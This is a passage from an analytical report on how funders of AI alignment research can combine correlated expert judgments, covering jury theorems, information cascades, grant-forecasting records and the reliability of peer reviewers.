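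At η = 1, the overconfident split wastes only 1.3 percent of the budget. If each adviser's error variance is three times the variance of true values, the funder chooses a 74/26 split when the right one is 63/37, which wastes only 3 percent. The funder gains more from getting better advice than from correctly discounting bad advice. With constant returns, the expected gain from picking the top-scoring agenda over a random one is proportional to the square root of reliability, so replacing one network of ten advisers with two networks of five raises that gain by 9 percent.

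A funder can't infer ρ from how much its advisers agree, because advisers who are all nearly right also agree. If advisers' errors vary as much as the agendas' true values, the correlation between two advisers' scores is (1 + ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.5, that correlation would be 0.75, so the earlier method of having two people score the same agendas would put the reliability of one person's score at 0.75 when it is actually 0.5.

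The figures from other fields in Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* have the same problem, because they are correlations between judgments rather than between errors. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five facts, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The correlations were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. A correlation of 0.60 between judgments implies a correlation between errors of ρ = 0.2 if the errors have the same variance as the truth, and about 0.47 if they have three times the variance.

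Broomell and Budescu also modelled where such correlations come from. In their model, experts form opinions by weighing cues, and the correlation between opinions depends most on the correlation between cues. Suppose one evaluator judges research teams only by their publications and another only by what senior researchers say about them. If those cues correlate at 0.8, the evaluators' opinions will too, even though they looked at different evidence. Random error lowers the correlation between opinions, so a panel can also disagree a lot because its members are careless. A funder looking for independent advice therefore needs people whose evidence isn't strongly correlated, and disagreement alone doesn't show that it has found them.

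### When a less expert outsider helps

Let *V* be the error variance of the panel's average and *W* that of an outsider whose errors are independent of the panel's. If both are unbiased and the funder gives them equal weight, the combined estimate has variance (V + W)/4. This is lower than *V* whenever

W < 3V

For the ten connected advisers, *V* is 0.55σ², so the outsider helps if *W* is below 1.65σ². The outsider can therefore help even when noticeably worse than any single panel member, whose error variance is σ². An outsider as good as a member lowers the variance to 0.39σ², while an eleventh insider would lower it only to about 0.545σ².

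This rule gives one outsider as much weight as ten insiders together, which many panels would resist. If the funder treats the outsider as an ordinary eleventh member, the variance is 0.46σ², still much lower than if the eleventh member were another insider. The best weight for the outsider is V/(V + W), and with that weight any unbiased, independent outsider helps at least a little.

A weak adviser's value depends on how independent their errors are from those of other advisers. Take an expert with an error variance of 1 and a second adviser with an error variance of 4. If their errors are independent, the second adviser should get 20 percent of the weight. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the best weight is zero. At 0.8 it is minus 33 percent, because the second adviser is then mainly useful for estimating the error they share. In practice nobody knows the correlation well enough to use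 negative weights, and a small error in it could do the kind of damage DeMiguel and colleagues found in stock portfolios. But Broomell and Budescu report a usable lesson from Hogarth's 1978 work, that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than just adding those with the best individual records.

The rule holds only if the outsider is unbiased. If the outsider has a bias of *b* on the agenda in question, the expected squared error is (V + W + b²)/4, and the condition becomes W + b² < 3V. With the ten connected advisers, an outsider who is as good as a member apart from this bias meets the condition only if *b* is below about 0.8σ.

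The theory example shows why this is hard to manage. The mathematician's 75, averaged with a score of 45, gave theory the correct 60. As a sixth vote beside five scores of 45, it would have brought theory only to 50, a tie with interpretability. But suppose the panel was right and theory deserves 45. The mathematician, who marks theory up by 15, gives it 60. The equal average is 52.5, above interpretability's 50, so the second opinion leads the funder to back the wrong agenda. An outsider who champions an agenda can supply arguments that the panel has missed, but for a score the funder would do better to ask someone with no stake in the agenda.

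### Biases that change the choice

A bias that raises every agenda's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged and, with diminishing returns, barely affects the split. Suppose the shrunk estimates of 2.6 and 1.7 from the earlier example are correct. If evaluators add 1 to both, the logarithmic split moves from 60/40 to 57/43 and wastes 0.2 percent of the budget. If they add 1 to the second agenda only, the ranking reverses, the split becomes 49/51 and the waste is 2.6 percent. With constant returns, adding 1 to both would waste nothing, but adding 1 to the second only would send all the money to the worse agenda.

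A bias towards a type of agenda also weakens hedging. Evaluators who overrate experimental work will overrate interpretability, model evaluations and many other agendas. A funder that spreads its money over ten of these is protected against misjudging any one of them, but not against overrating experimental work in general. To hedge against that, it has to fund agendas it underrates because of this bias.

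### Juries with correlated votes

Panels often vote on proposals instead of averaging scores. The classic argument for adding voters is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that one of two options is correct and that voters decide independently, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right. Under these assumptions, the majority in any odd-sized group is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

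The theorem's weak assumption is that voters judge independently. Ladha (1992) showed that the theorem can still hold when votes are positively correlated, provided the average correlation stays below a limit. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski 2008) explains that this limit falls as the group gets larger. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2017) proves more generally that a large group converges on the truth under a suitable voting rule if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. That can happen in a big society where each person is connected to only a few others, but it is much less plausible for a few dozen grantmakers who know one another.

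A crowd also can't be more reliable than the small set of sources its members all rely on, according to a result of Dietrich and List that Pivato cites. If all evaluators base their view of an agenda on one review that is right 70 percent of the time, their vote can't be right more often than that. With three independent reviews of the same quality, the limit rises to 78 percent.

Correlation can make a group worse than one of its members. Kaniovski gives a formula for voters with equal accuracy and equal correlations, assuming no further dependence among three or more votes. If three independent voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 57.6 percent, and all three voters are wrong 21 percent of the time, up from 6 percent. Kaniovski also constructed another set of voting patterns in which correlation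 has no effect on the majority's accuracy. So correlations between pairs of voters are enough to calculate the variance of an average score, but not the accuracy of a majority vote.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, trace the problem to questions on which the available evidence misleads nearly everyone. They replace Condorcet's assumption with a weaker one that allows voters to be worse than chance on some questions, as long as any given degree of competence is at least as common as the same degree of incompetence. Under this assumption, larger groups are still more reliable on average, but they no longer approach certainty.

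Suppose each evaluator is right 70 percent of the time on four questions out of five, and only 30 percent of the time on the fifth, where the evidence is misleading. One evaluator is then right 62 percent of the time overall, a majority of 11 is right 75 percent of the time, and a very large group approaches 80 percent. On the misleading questions, accuracy falls from 30 percent for one evaluator to 8 percent for 11, and then towards zero. A larger panel therefore does better across many decisions, but it makes the wrong answer almost certain on questions where evaluators share a bias. If the value of theory is such a question, a funder would be better off following one evaluator chosen at random than taking a vote.

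### Information cascades

So far the advisers have judged separately, but funders often see what other funders have done first. This can destroy the value of independent judgments even when everyone reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which someone does best to copy earlier choices, regardless of their own information.

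In their simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. In the grant version, each funder reads a proposal, forms an impression that is right with probability *p*, and sees earlier funders' decisions but not their impressions. The first funder follows its own impression. If the second funder's impression contradicts the first decision, the evidence is balanced, so the second funder tosses a coin. If the first two funders say no, the third should also say no, even if it liked the proposal, because two refusals outweigh one favourable impression. The fourth funder therefore learns nothing new from the third's refusal and is in the same position as the third, as is every funder after it.

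At p = 0.7, one sequence in four ends in the wrong cascade, though the figure depends on how funders break ties. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) assumes that people follow their own impression when the evidence is balanced, which lowers the error rate to 16 percent. Pooling the information would do far better in either case, since a majority of 21 independent impressions would be wrong less than 3 percent of the time. Even when impressions are barely better than guesses, a cascade starts after fewer than four people, on average, have acted on their own information.

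A team that two funders have refused may therefore face further refusals that add no evidence to the first two. Likewise, the later backers of a fashionable agenda may add no evidence to the first few. Because a cascade rests on so little information, modest public evidence can overturn it, which is one possible explanation for sudden swings in opinion.

The model bears on Lewars's suggestion that professional funders compare notes. Funders who exchange only verdicts risk a cascade. Sharing the observations behind those verdicts keeps each funder's evidence available to the others, so enough contrary impressions will eventually change the decision. Writing down a score before learning what others decided also helps. Dietrich and Spiekermann likewise defend discussion, since sharing evidence can make each voter more competent, but none of this removes a bias that everyone's impressions shared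 from the start.

Real grantmaking is less rigid than the model. Funders can give small or large amounts, which reveals more about their opinions than a yes or no. They also differ in expertise and in what they value, so a refusal may mean only that the proposal didn't suit that funder.

### Many deciders using one ranking

Independent judgments can be valuable even if nobody averages them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that hire one candidate each from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use a private ranking or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. They proved that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm prefers the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though the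 two would hire better candidates overall if both used their private rankings.

One condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second then does better with an independent ranking of its own than with the next name on its rival's list. The other condition is that the second firm does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a stronger candidate.

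Suppose, for example, that three proposals are worth 10, 5 and 0 units, and two funders can back one each. Their rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, set so that each pair of proposals in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability. If both funders use the same ranking, the second funder's pick is worth 5.00 units on average. If the second funder has its own equally accurate ranking, the average rises to 5.27, because it can pick a good proposal that the first ranking placed last.

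Suppose the shared ranking is more accurate and puts the best proposal first 60 percent of the time instead of 57. A funder that cares only about the value of its own grant should then use it whatever the other funder does. If both use it, they get 12.39 units together, slightly less than the 12.41 they would get if each used its own private ranking. Funders who care about the combined result do better if one uses the shared ranking and the other its own, which gives them 12.54.

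The loss is small in this example and in others. It was about 4 percent in a case that Kleinberg and Raghavan computed with three candidates and normally distributed noise. With three firms and four candidates, average value fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Whether independence helps also depends on the kind of noise. It always helps in the Mallows model, and it helps with normal noise when there are three candidates. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, it makes no difference. In one case with 15 candidates, the second firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which derives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market with advice, concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets, but leaves the question open for other models.

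These models treat the shared ranking's errors as random. A persistent shared bias is more serious for a funder because the same agendas lose every time. Suppose each evaluator has a 30 percent chance of funding a good but unfashionable agenda. If five evaluators with their own budgets judge independently, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one funds it. If they all rely on the same opinion, the chance stays at 30 percent. Independence also makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because a harmful project that each evaluator has a 30 percent chance of mistaking for a good one has the same 83 percent chance of being funded.

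## Scored forecasts about grants and research results

A few funders have recorded probabilities for specific outcomes, such as a team hiring two researchers by a given date, and scored these predictions later. These records come closest to a direct test of grantmakers' judgment, because nobody can check an estimate of a research agenda's value.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half of all grants reach their milestones, someone who always says "50 percent" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a funder choose between grants. A useful forecaster also has resolution, which means events given high probabilities happen much more often than events given low ones.

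The Brier score measures both. It counts an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and averages the squared errors:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose five of ten grants will reach their milestones. A cautious grantmaker says 50 percent for all ten. A better-informed colleague picks out five promising grants and gives them 80 percent each, and gives the other five 20 percent. Four of the promising grants succeed and so does one of the others. If the colleague had been bolder, and had said 100 percent and 0 percent for the same two groups, the score would have been worse:

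| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% for five, 20% for five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 100% for five, 0% for five | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The columns add up by a standard identity:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened, here (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for the bold forecasts. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate, here (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is largest, at 0.25, when half the events happen. Resolution divided by uncertainty is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain. That share is 36 percent for both the 80/20 forecasts and the overconfident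 bold ones, because both sort the grants the same way.

### Open Philanthropy's record

Grant investigators at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, could add predictions to the write-up of any grant they recommended. Prieto (2022) reviewed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions across all the causes the organisation funded. Of the 1,345 that had come due, they had scored 382 as true and 361 as false.

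The grant investigators' average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.250 they would have got by always forecasting 50 percent. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150. Prieto warns that those forecasters answered different questions and could update their answers, whereas grant investigators forecast once.

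Calibration was good over most of the range. Events given 10 percent or less had an average forecast of 6 percent and happened 12 percent of the time. But events given more than 90 percent happened only slightly more than half the time, presumably five times out of eight. There were only eight because forecasts of exactly 90 percent counted in the group below. If each of the eight had a 95 percent chance of happening, there would be less than a 1 percent chance of three or more failures, so bad luck is a poor explanation. Still, eight cases are too few to show how overconfident the staff were when they felt nearly certain.

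In slides for a workshop that June, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), Prieto split the score into its parts:

0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

The miscalibration of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about 6 percentage points between the probabilities investigators gave and how often the predicted events happened. Eliminating it would improve the score only to 0.213. The main weakness is the low resolution of 0.037, which means the forecasts explained about 15 percent of the 0.250 variance in outcomes. A grantmaker would get the same resolution by sorting predictions into two equal piles, one in which 69 percent came true and one in which 31 percent did.

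Investigators produced most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the organisation's internal forecasting guide, suspected that people can become calibrated just by thinking about the limits of what they know, while resolution requires researching each question. If so, the 15 percent is more a measure of quick guesses than of the care that goes into a grant decision. But Prieto saw no sign that accuracy was improving over time, so practice alone didn't seem to help.

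Readers of the review on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it too kind about calibration. One pointed out that the forecasts were slightly too extreme in five of the ten probability groups, and that five weak signs in the same direction add up. In the discussion under Open Philanthropy's post, Prieto ran three further checks:

- Pooling all forecasts into those above and below 50 percent showed overconfidence, but within the margin of error.
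- A measure that Metaculus uses, on which a score between 0 and 1 indicates overconfidence, came out at 0.175. Prieto had no margin of error for it.
- A straight line through the ten points of the calibration curve had a slope between 0.772 and 0.996 (a 95 percent interval), where 1 would be perfect.

Prieto considered the slope the strongest of these. But it gives the group of eight forecasts the same weight as groups of 40 or more, and another reader suggested fitting the line to all 743 predictions instead. Nobody could test for optimism, because only 2 percent of the predictions were about something bad happening.

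Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often predict the outcomes of grants, but it appears to have published no accuracy figures since 2022. Newer figures would be valuable because AI grantmaking has grown so much. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, which paid for outside work on forecasting.

### Who set the questions and who marked the answers

The investigator who wrote a prediction usually scored it too. Prieto acknowledges that investigators may have picked easy questions or resolved ambiguous ones in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. The scored predictions also aren't a random sample. Another 487 were overdue for scoring, mainly because staff tend to wait until a grant comes up for renewal to score its predictions, and 115 were marked "not assessed".

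A forecasting score depends on how hard the questions were as well as on how honestly they were scored. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that anyone can look well calibrated by giving 50 percent to the toss of a fair coin. Having people without special knowledge answer the same questions would provide a baseline. Open Philanthropy collected only one forecast per question, so its score of 0.217 might reflect mediocre forecasts of ordinary questions or good forecasts of hard ones. One reader suggested that investigators had chosen to predict whatever they were most unsure about, which would lower their resolution.

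A more serious limit for an alignment funder is that most of the published examples are about milestones, such as opening offices in two European countries or hiring a communications person within nine months. A team can meet all its milestones even if its research agenda produces nothing useful.

Some questions concerned the quality of the work, but they relied on the opinion of someone close to the funder. In one example, an investigator gave a 75 percent chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. In another, the investigator gave an 80 percent chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Suppose an investigator and a trusted expert both overrate experimental research. If the investigator predicts that the expert will praise an interpretability project and the expert does, the prediction counts as correct, so the investigator scores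 better the more closely their biases match.

Open Philanthropy logged predictions only for grants it had approved. A funder that refused every theory proposal could therefore have a perfect forecasting record.

Nearly half the predictions were for two years ahead or less, and only 13 percent were for four years or more. The longer-range ones were about as accurate as the rest, but Prieto suspects that investigators avoided long-range questions that looked hard. Whether a research agenda makes very capable AI safer is a question of that kind. Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from past exercises in forecasting ten or more years ahead, because many forecasts were too vague to score, few came with probabilities, and often nobody had planned to check them.

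### Two other funders' records

Staff at the charity evaluator GiveWell made 660 grant forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 that had resolved. Events given less than a 50 percent chance happened somewhat more often than forecast, and events given more than a 50 percent chance happened somewhat less often. For instance, events given a 10 to 20 percent chance had an average forecast of 17 percent, and 25 percent of them happened. This is the same mild overconfidence as at Open Philanthropy, even though GiveWell has better data, such as grantees' counts of how many people use chlorinated water.

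GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were too optimistic about timelines. In January 2022 it gave a 60 percent chance that, by April 2023, it would estimate a water programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By April it hadn't updated the estimate because it had too little new data. This forecast was about value, unlike most of Open Philanthropy's published examples. But GiveWell would have scored it using its own cost-effectiveness model, so an error in the model's assumptions could have affected both the forecast and the result.

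The best-known check on small, speculative grants closer to AI safety is by an outsider. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up the outcomes of 23 grants, each at least two years old, from two early rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund in the effective altruism community.

| Outcome, in Sempere's judgment | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
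| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, and six had unclear outcomes. The success rate was 48 percent if all six failed and 74 percent if all six succeeded. Sempere relied mostly on quick web searches and at first treated a lack of visible results as a sign of failure, but then found that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The six unclear grants received 36 percent of the money, so the success rate is even less certain when measured by value.

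The fund had given no probabilities in advance, so these results can't show whether it was calibrated. A success rate of about half could also be right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes. Sempere did find that people with a record of doing what they applied to do had done significantly better. This suggests that a track record gives evaluators some useful information, but newcomers with an unfamiliar agenda don't have one.

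Sempere's judgments of success had the same problem as the fund's own. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and the average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its real value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which nobody had measured.

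### Predicting which research ideas will work

Machine learning experiments give a cleaner test because they produce a number that doesn't depend on an evaluator's opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safety training. Without showing the results, they asked people and models which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks.

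For the human test, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, including alignment. Most had published on their topic. The researchers judged 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each. The majority vote of the five was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance. Using only the best researcher on each topic raised this to 60.0 percent, but Wen and colleagues picked those researchers by their results on the same questions. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 older pairs and connected to a paper search tool got 64.4 percent.

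With 45 pairs, these figures correspond to 22, 27 and 29 right answers, and the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The pairs were also unusually hard, since the same system scored 77 percent on the full set of 1,585. The experts may therefore do better than chance on typical pairs. The result still counts against the hope that five specialists can make up for one another's mistakes.

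The experts also seem to have made some of the same mistakes as each other. On average, each one agreed with the majority 75.1 percent of the time, whereas five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's toss counts towards it. To reach 75 percent, each expert would need about a 71 percent chance of choosing whichever idea the group tended to favour, which implies a correlation of just under 0.2 between any two experts. Shared knowledge could produce such a correlation, but the majority did no better than chance, so most of it was probably shared error. Wen and colleagues identified one likely source of this error. When the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one, it often misled the experts, but not the trained model.

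That bias would favour theory, the opposite of the bias in the earlier example. It's weak evidence about alignment funders, because they judge teams and long programmes as well as methods, but it shows that specialists can share a bias about research without knowing it.

The trained model had learned from results, which human evaluators of alignment agendas can rarely do. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did little better than chance. The trained system was right on 21 of 33 comparisons (63.6 percent) drawn from unpublished projects. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar improvement from a much smaller model, which reached 77.1 percent after training on about 10,600 pairs, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without such training. They had no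 human baseline, and they compared results from different papers, which Wen and colleagues had avoided because differences in set-up can determine which method does better.

The newest models do better without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five of them to predict how much each of 269 proposed changes would improve or worsen a machine learning system. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 percent of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49 percent of the variation in results. The worst, Kimi K3, scored 69 percent and 13 percent. Accuracy varied a lot by task. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94 percent of the variation on one task and 39 percent on another, so a funder can't assume that an evaluator who is reliable about one agenda is equally reliable about the next.

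All five models' predictions were too extreme, like the grantmakers', and would have been more accurate with further shrinkage. Calibration depends on how much the actual change rises for each unit of predicted change, and a slope below 1 means the predictions were too extreme. That slope equals the share of variation explained divided by the slope Bansal and colleagues report, so it is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80, for Opus 5.5 and 0.62 for Kimi K3. It is below 1 for the other three models too. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because Opus 5.5's predictions rose by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change. But when information is poor, a forecaster who shrinks noisy estimates properly will always fall short on the largest changes, since nobody could have known in advance how large they would be.

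In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given earlier results from the same project. The models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. *TasteVal* mainly tests how well a researcher designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem. On that test, Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing time (an estimated 2.3 times as efficient, 95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Alignment agendas have no agreed scoring rule either. *TasteVal* doesn't test the ability to judge which problems are worth solving, which is what a funder needs most.

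According to *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), giving models the results of earlier experiments can improve their ranking of new experiments more than switching models or having them reason for longer. Results from some research settings also helped in others. This is a reason for funders to record the outcomes of past grants, including failures, in a form that later evaluators can use.

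The best AI systems now roughly match professional forecasters on general questions about world events. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals on Metaculus led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

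### Knowing which judgments to trust

People may be better at judging their own reliability than at predicting results. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts and models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right about 20 percent of the time, and the models between 14 and 26 percent. Both also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent whatever rating they gave. Several newer models have come out since then, so this gap may have narrowed.

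If alignment evaluators have the same ability, a funder should ask them to estimate each agenda's value and rate how much they trust each estimate. The funder could then use the ratings to decide how far to shrink each estimate. However, the experts in *SciPredict* were judging well-defined experiments in established sciences, and a person who thinks theory is a dead end may be as confident about that as about anything else.

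### Using a forecasting record to set a hedge

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 60 percent chance happen 60 percent of the time. Calibrated probabilities already allow for the noise in the forecaster's information, so they need no further shrinkage. Suppose a calibrated evaluator gives two agendas a 60 and a 40 percent chance of producing equally valuable results. With logarithmic returns, the funder should split its money 60/40. Moving to 55/45 out of modesty would count the same uncertainty twice.

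A calibrated evaluator who knows little will give every grant nearly the same probability of success, so the forecasts will have low resolution. A funder who allocates money by those forecasts will split it almost evenly, without a separate rule for hedging.

A funder should correct for overconfidence, and the slope of the calibration curve suggests by how much. For example, raw forecasts of 90 and 30 percent would give a 75/25 split. If the slope is 0.772, the bottom of Open Philanthropy's interval, the funder should move each forecast about 23 percent of the way towards 50 percent. The forecasts become 81 and 35 percent, and the split becomes 70/30. So even a pessimistic reading of the 2022 data justifies only a little extra hedging, except perhaps when an evaluator claims to be nearly certain.

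The 15 percent of variation explained should not be used as the reliability *r* in the shrinkage formula. It understates how well investigators judged each project's odds, because chance affects whether a grantee hits a deadline, and even someone who knew the true odds would explain well under 100 percent of the outcomes. But it may overstate how well a funder can judge the value of an agenda, which is much harder to judge than whether a team will hire someone.

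Prieto's slides also make the point that good foresight doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an event's likelihood is unrelated to its importance. Suppose an evaluator correctly gives an interpretability team an 80 percent chance of finishing a tool and a theory team a 30 percent chance of proving a theorem. If the theorem would be worth four times as much as the tool, the expected values are 0.8 for the tool and 1.2 for the theorem, and theory should get 60 percent of money divided in proportion to expected value. If the evaluator shares a bias that halves the theorem's apparent value, its expected value falls to 0.6 and theory's share to 43 percent. Scoring the forecasts wouldn't reveal this error, because both probabilities were correct.

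Biases in the probabilities can also cancel out in an overall average. If an evaluator gives every milestone a 50 percent chance, and interpretability teams reach 35 percent of theirs while theory teams reach 65 percent, the combined record looks perfectly calibrated as long as there are equal numbers of each. A funder can catch this by scoring each agenda separately, but it would need about 45 independent forecasts on an agenda to distinguish a 15-point bias from chance. Open Philanthropy's write-ups had three to eight predictions each, so 45 forecasts would take six to fifteen grants, and more in practice because predictions about the same grant tend to succeed or fail together. A funder that makes only one or two theory grants a year would need years to collect enough forecasts.

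Changing who sets the questions would help sooner. One reader of the 2022 review proposed that a colleague read the write-up and then choose what the investigator has to predict. Prieto replied that Open Philanthropy was trying something similar, but that expanding it was hard because outsiders lack context, much of the information is confidential and investigators have little time. To test for shared bias, the funder would also need forecasts about proposals it refused, at least those that found money elsewhere, and judges from outside its usual circle of advisers. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE, a test of judgment about research proposals, scores answers against experts' preferences, so answers that reflect a bias the experts share would be marked correct.

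## Studies of how reliably reviewers choose research

A funder can measure part of its evaluators' error without waiting for results by having separate groups judge the same work. Conferences and science agencies have done this many times. Their reviewers do much the same job as alignment grantmakers, since in both cases a few busy experts read about a piece of research and decide whether it deserves support.

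### Papers judged by two committees

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, they disagreed about 203 of 882 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

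The committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers. Because the conference rejects roughly three papers in four, even committees that decided at random would have disagreed on only 35 percent of the 2021 papers. The inconsistency is easier to see among accepted papers. In both years, each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted.

The correlation between the committees' average scores, which is the reliability of one committee's average if their errors are independent, was 0.55 in 2014 and about 0.58 in 2021. The Spearman–Brown formula links this to *r*, the reliability of a single reviewer, when *n* reviewers contribute to the average:

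reliability of the average = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With three reviewers on each committee, the 2014 figure implies a reliability of 0.29 for a single reviewer, and the 2021 figure implies 0.31. If the 2021 committees had four reviewers each, the 2021 figure would imply 0.26.

Cortes and Lawrence got a higher figure by modelling about 6,000 individual scores. After correcting for how strict each reviewer was, they attributed half the remaining variance to the paper and half to the reviewer's personal opinion. The resulting 0.50 is the correlation between two single reviewers, but they treat it as a prediction of the correlation between committees and note that it fits the observed 0.55. Averaging three reviewers on each side should have raised the correlation to 0.75, about three standard errors above what they observed. The gap may exist because reviewers on the same committee influenced one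 another, and so agreed more among themselves than with the other committee.

The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the shared papers for a talk or other special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Similarly, pairs of grant reviewers in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* agreed 81 to 82 percent of the time on whether poorer applications were fundable, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time for the top-scoring ones. Some of this difference arises because few applications clear a high bar, so even two reviewers who guessed would mostly agree on rejections. Still, a funder looking for a few exceptional grants should expect another panel to choose different ones.

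Agreement within a committee was also a poor predictor of the other committee's decision. On 24 of the papers from 2021, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) broke the 2021 reviews into individual claims. They estimate that one reviewer raises only about 6 percent of the distinct issues that a large pool of reviewers would raise. Of the claims one committee made, 34.3 percent also appeared in the other committee's reviews. So reviewers often differ because they notice different things, and a funder can learn more by asking for their observations than by counting their votes.

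Some of those observations are wrong. Liu and colleagues found that the paper itself clearly refuted 18 percent of the concrete criticisms. They used a language model to check the criticisms against the published version, in which authors may already have fixed the problem.

Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy in which software compares each paper with a checklist of common criticisms before reviewers score it. In a small test with 20 people, the checklist cut the error in their ranking of papers by about half. But they measured error against the conference's own ranking, so any bias the conference reviewers shared would be treated as correct. They also warn that a shared checklist can make everyone overlook whatever it leaves out.

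### Grant applications

Grant reviewers are about as reliable as conference reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) draws on 89,284 usable reviews out of 134,991 collected from four Norwegian funders. The table compares its results with the NeurIPS figures.

| Reviews | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
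| NeurIPS 2021 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 0.50 |

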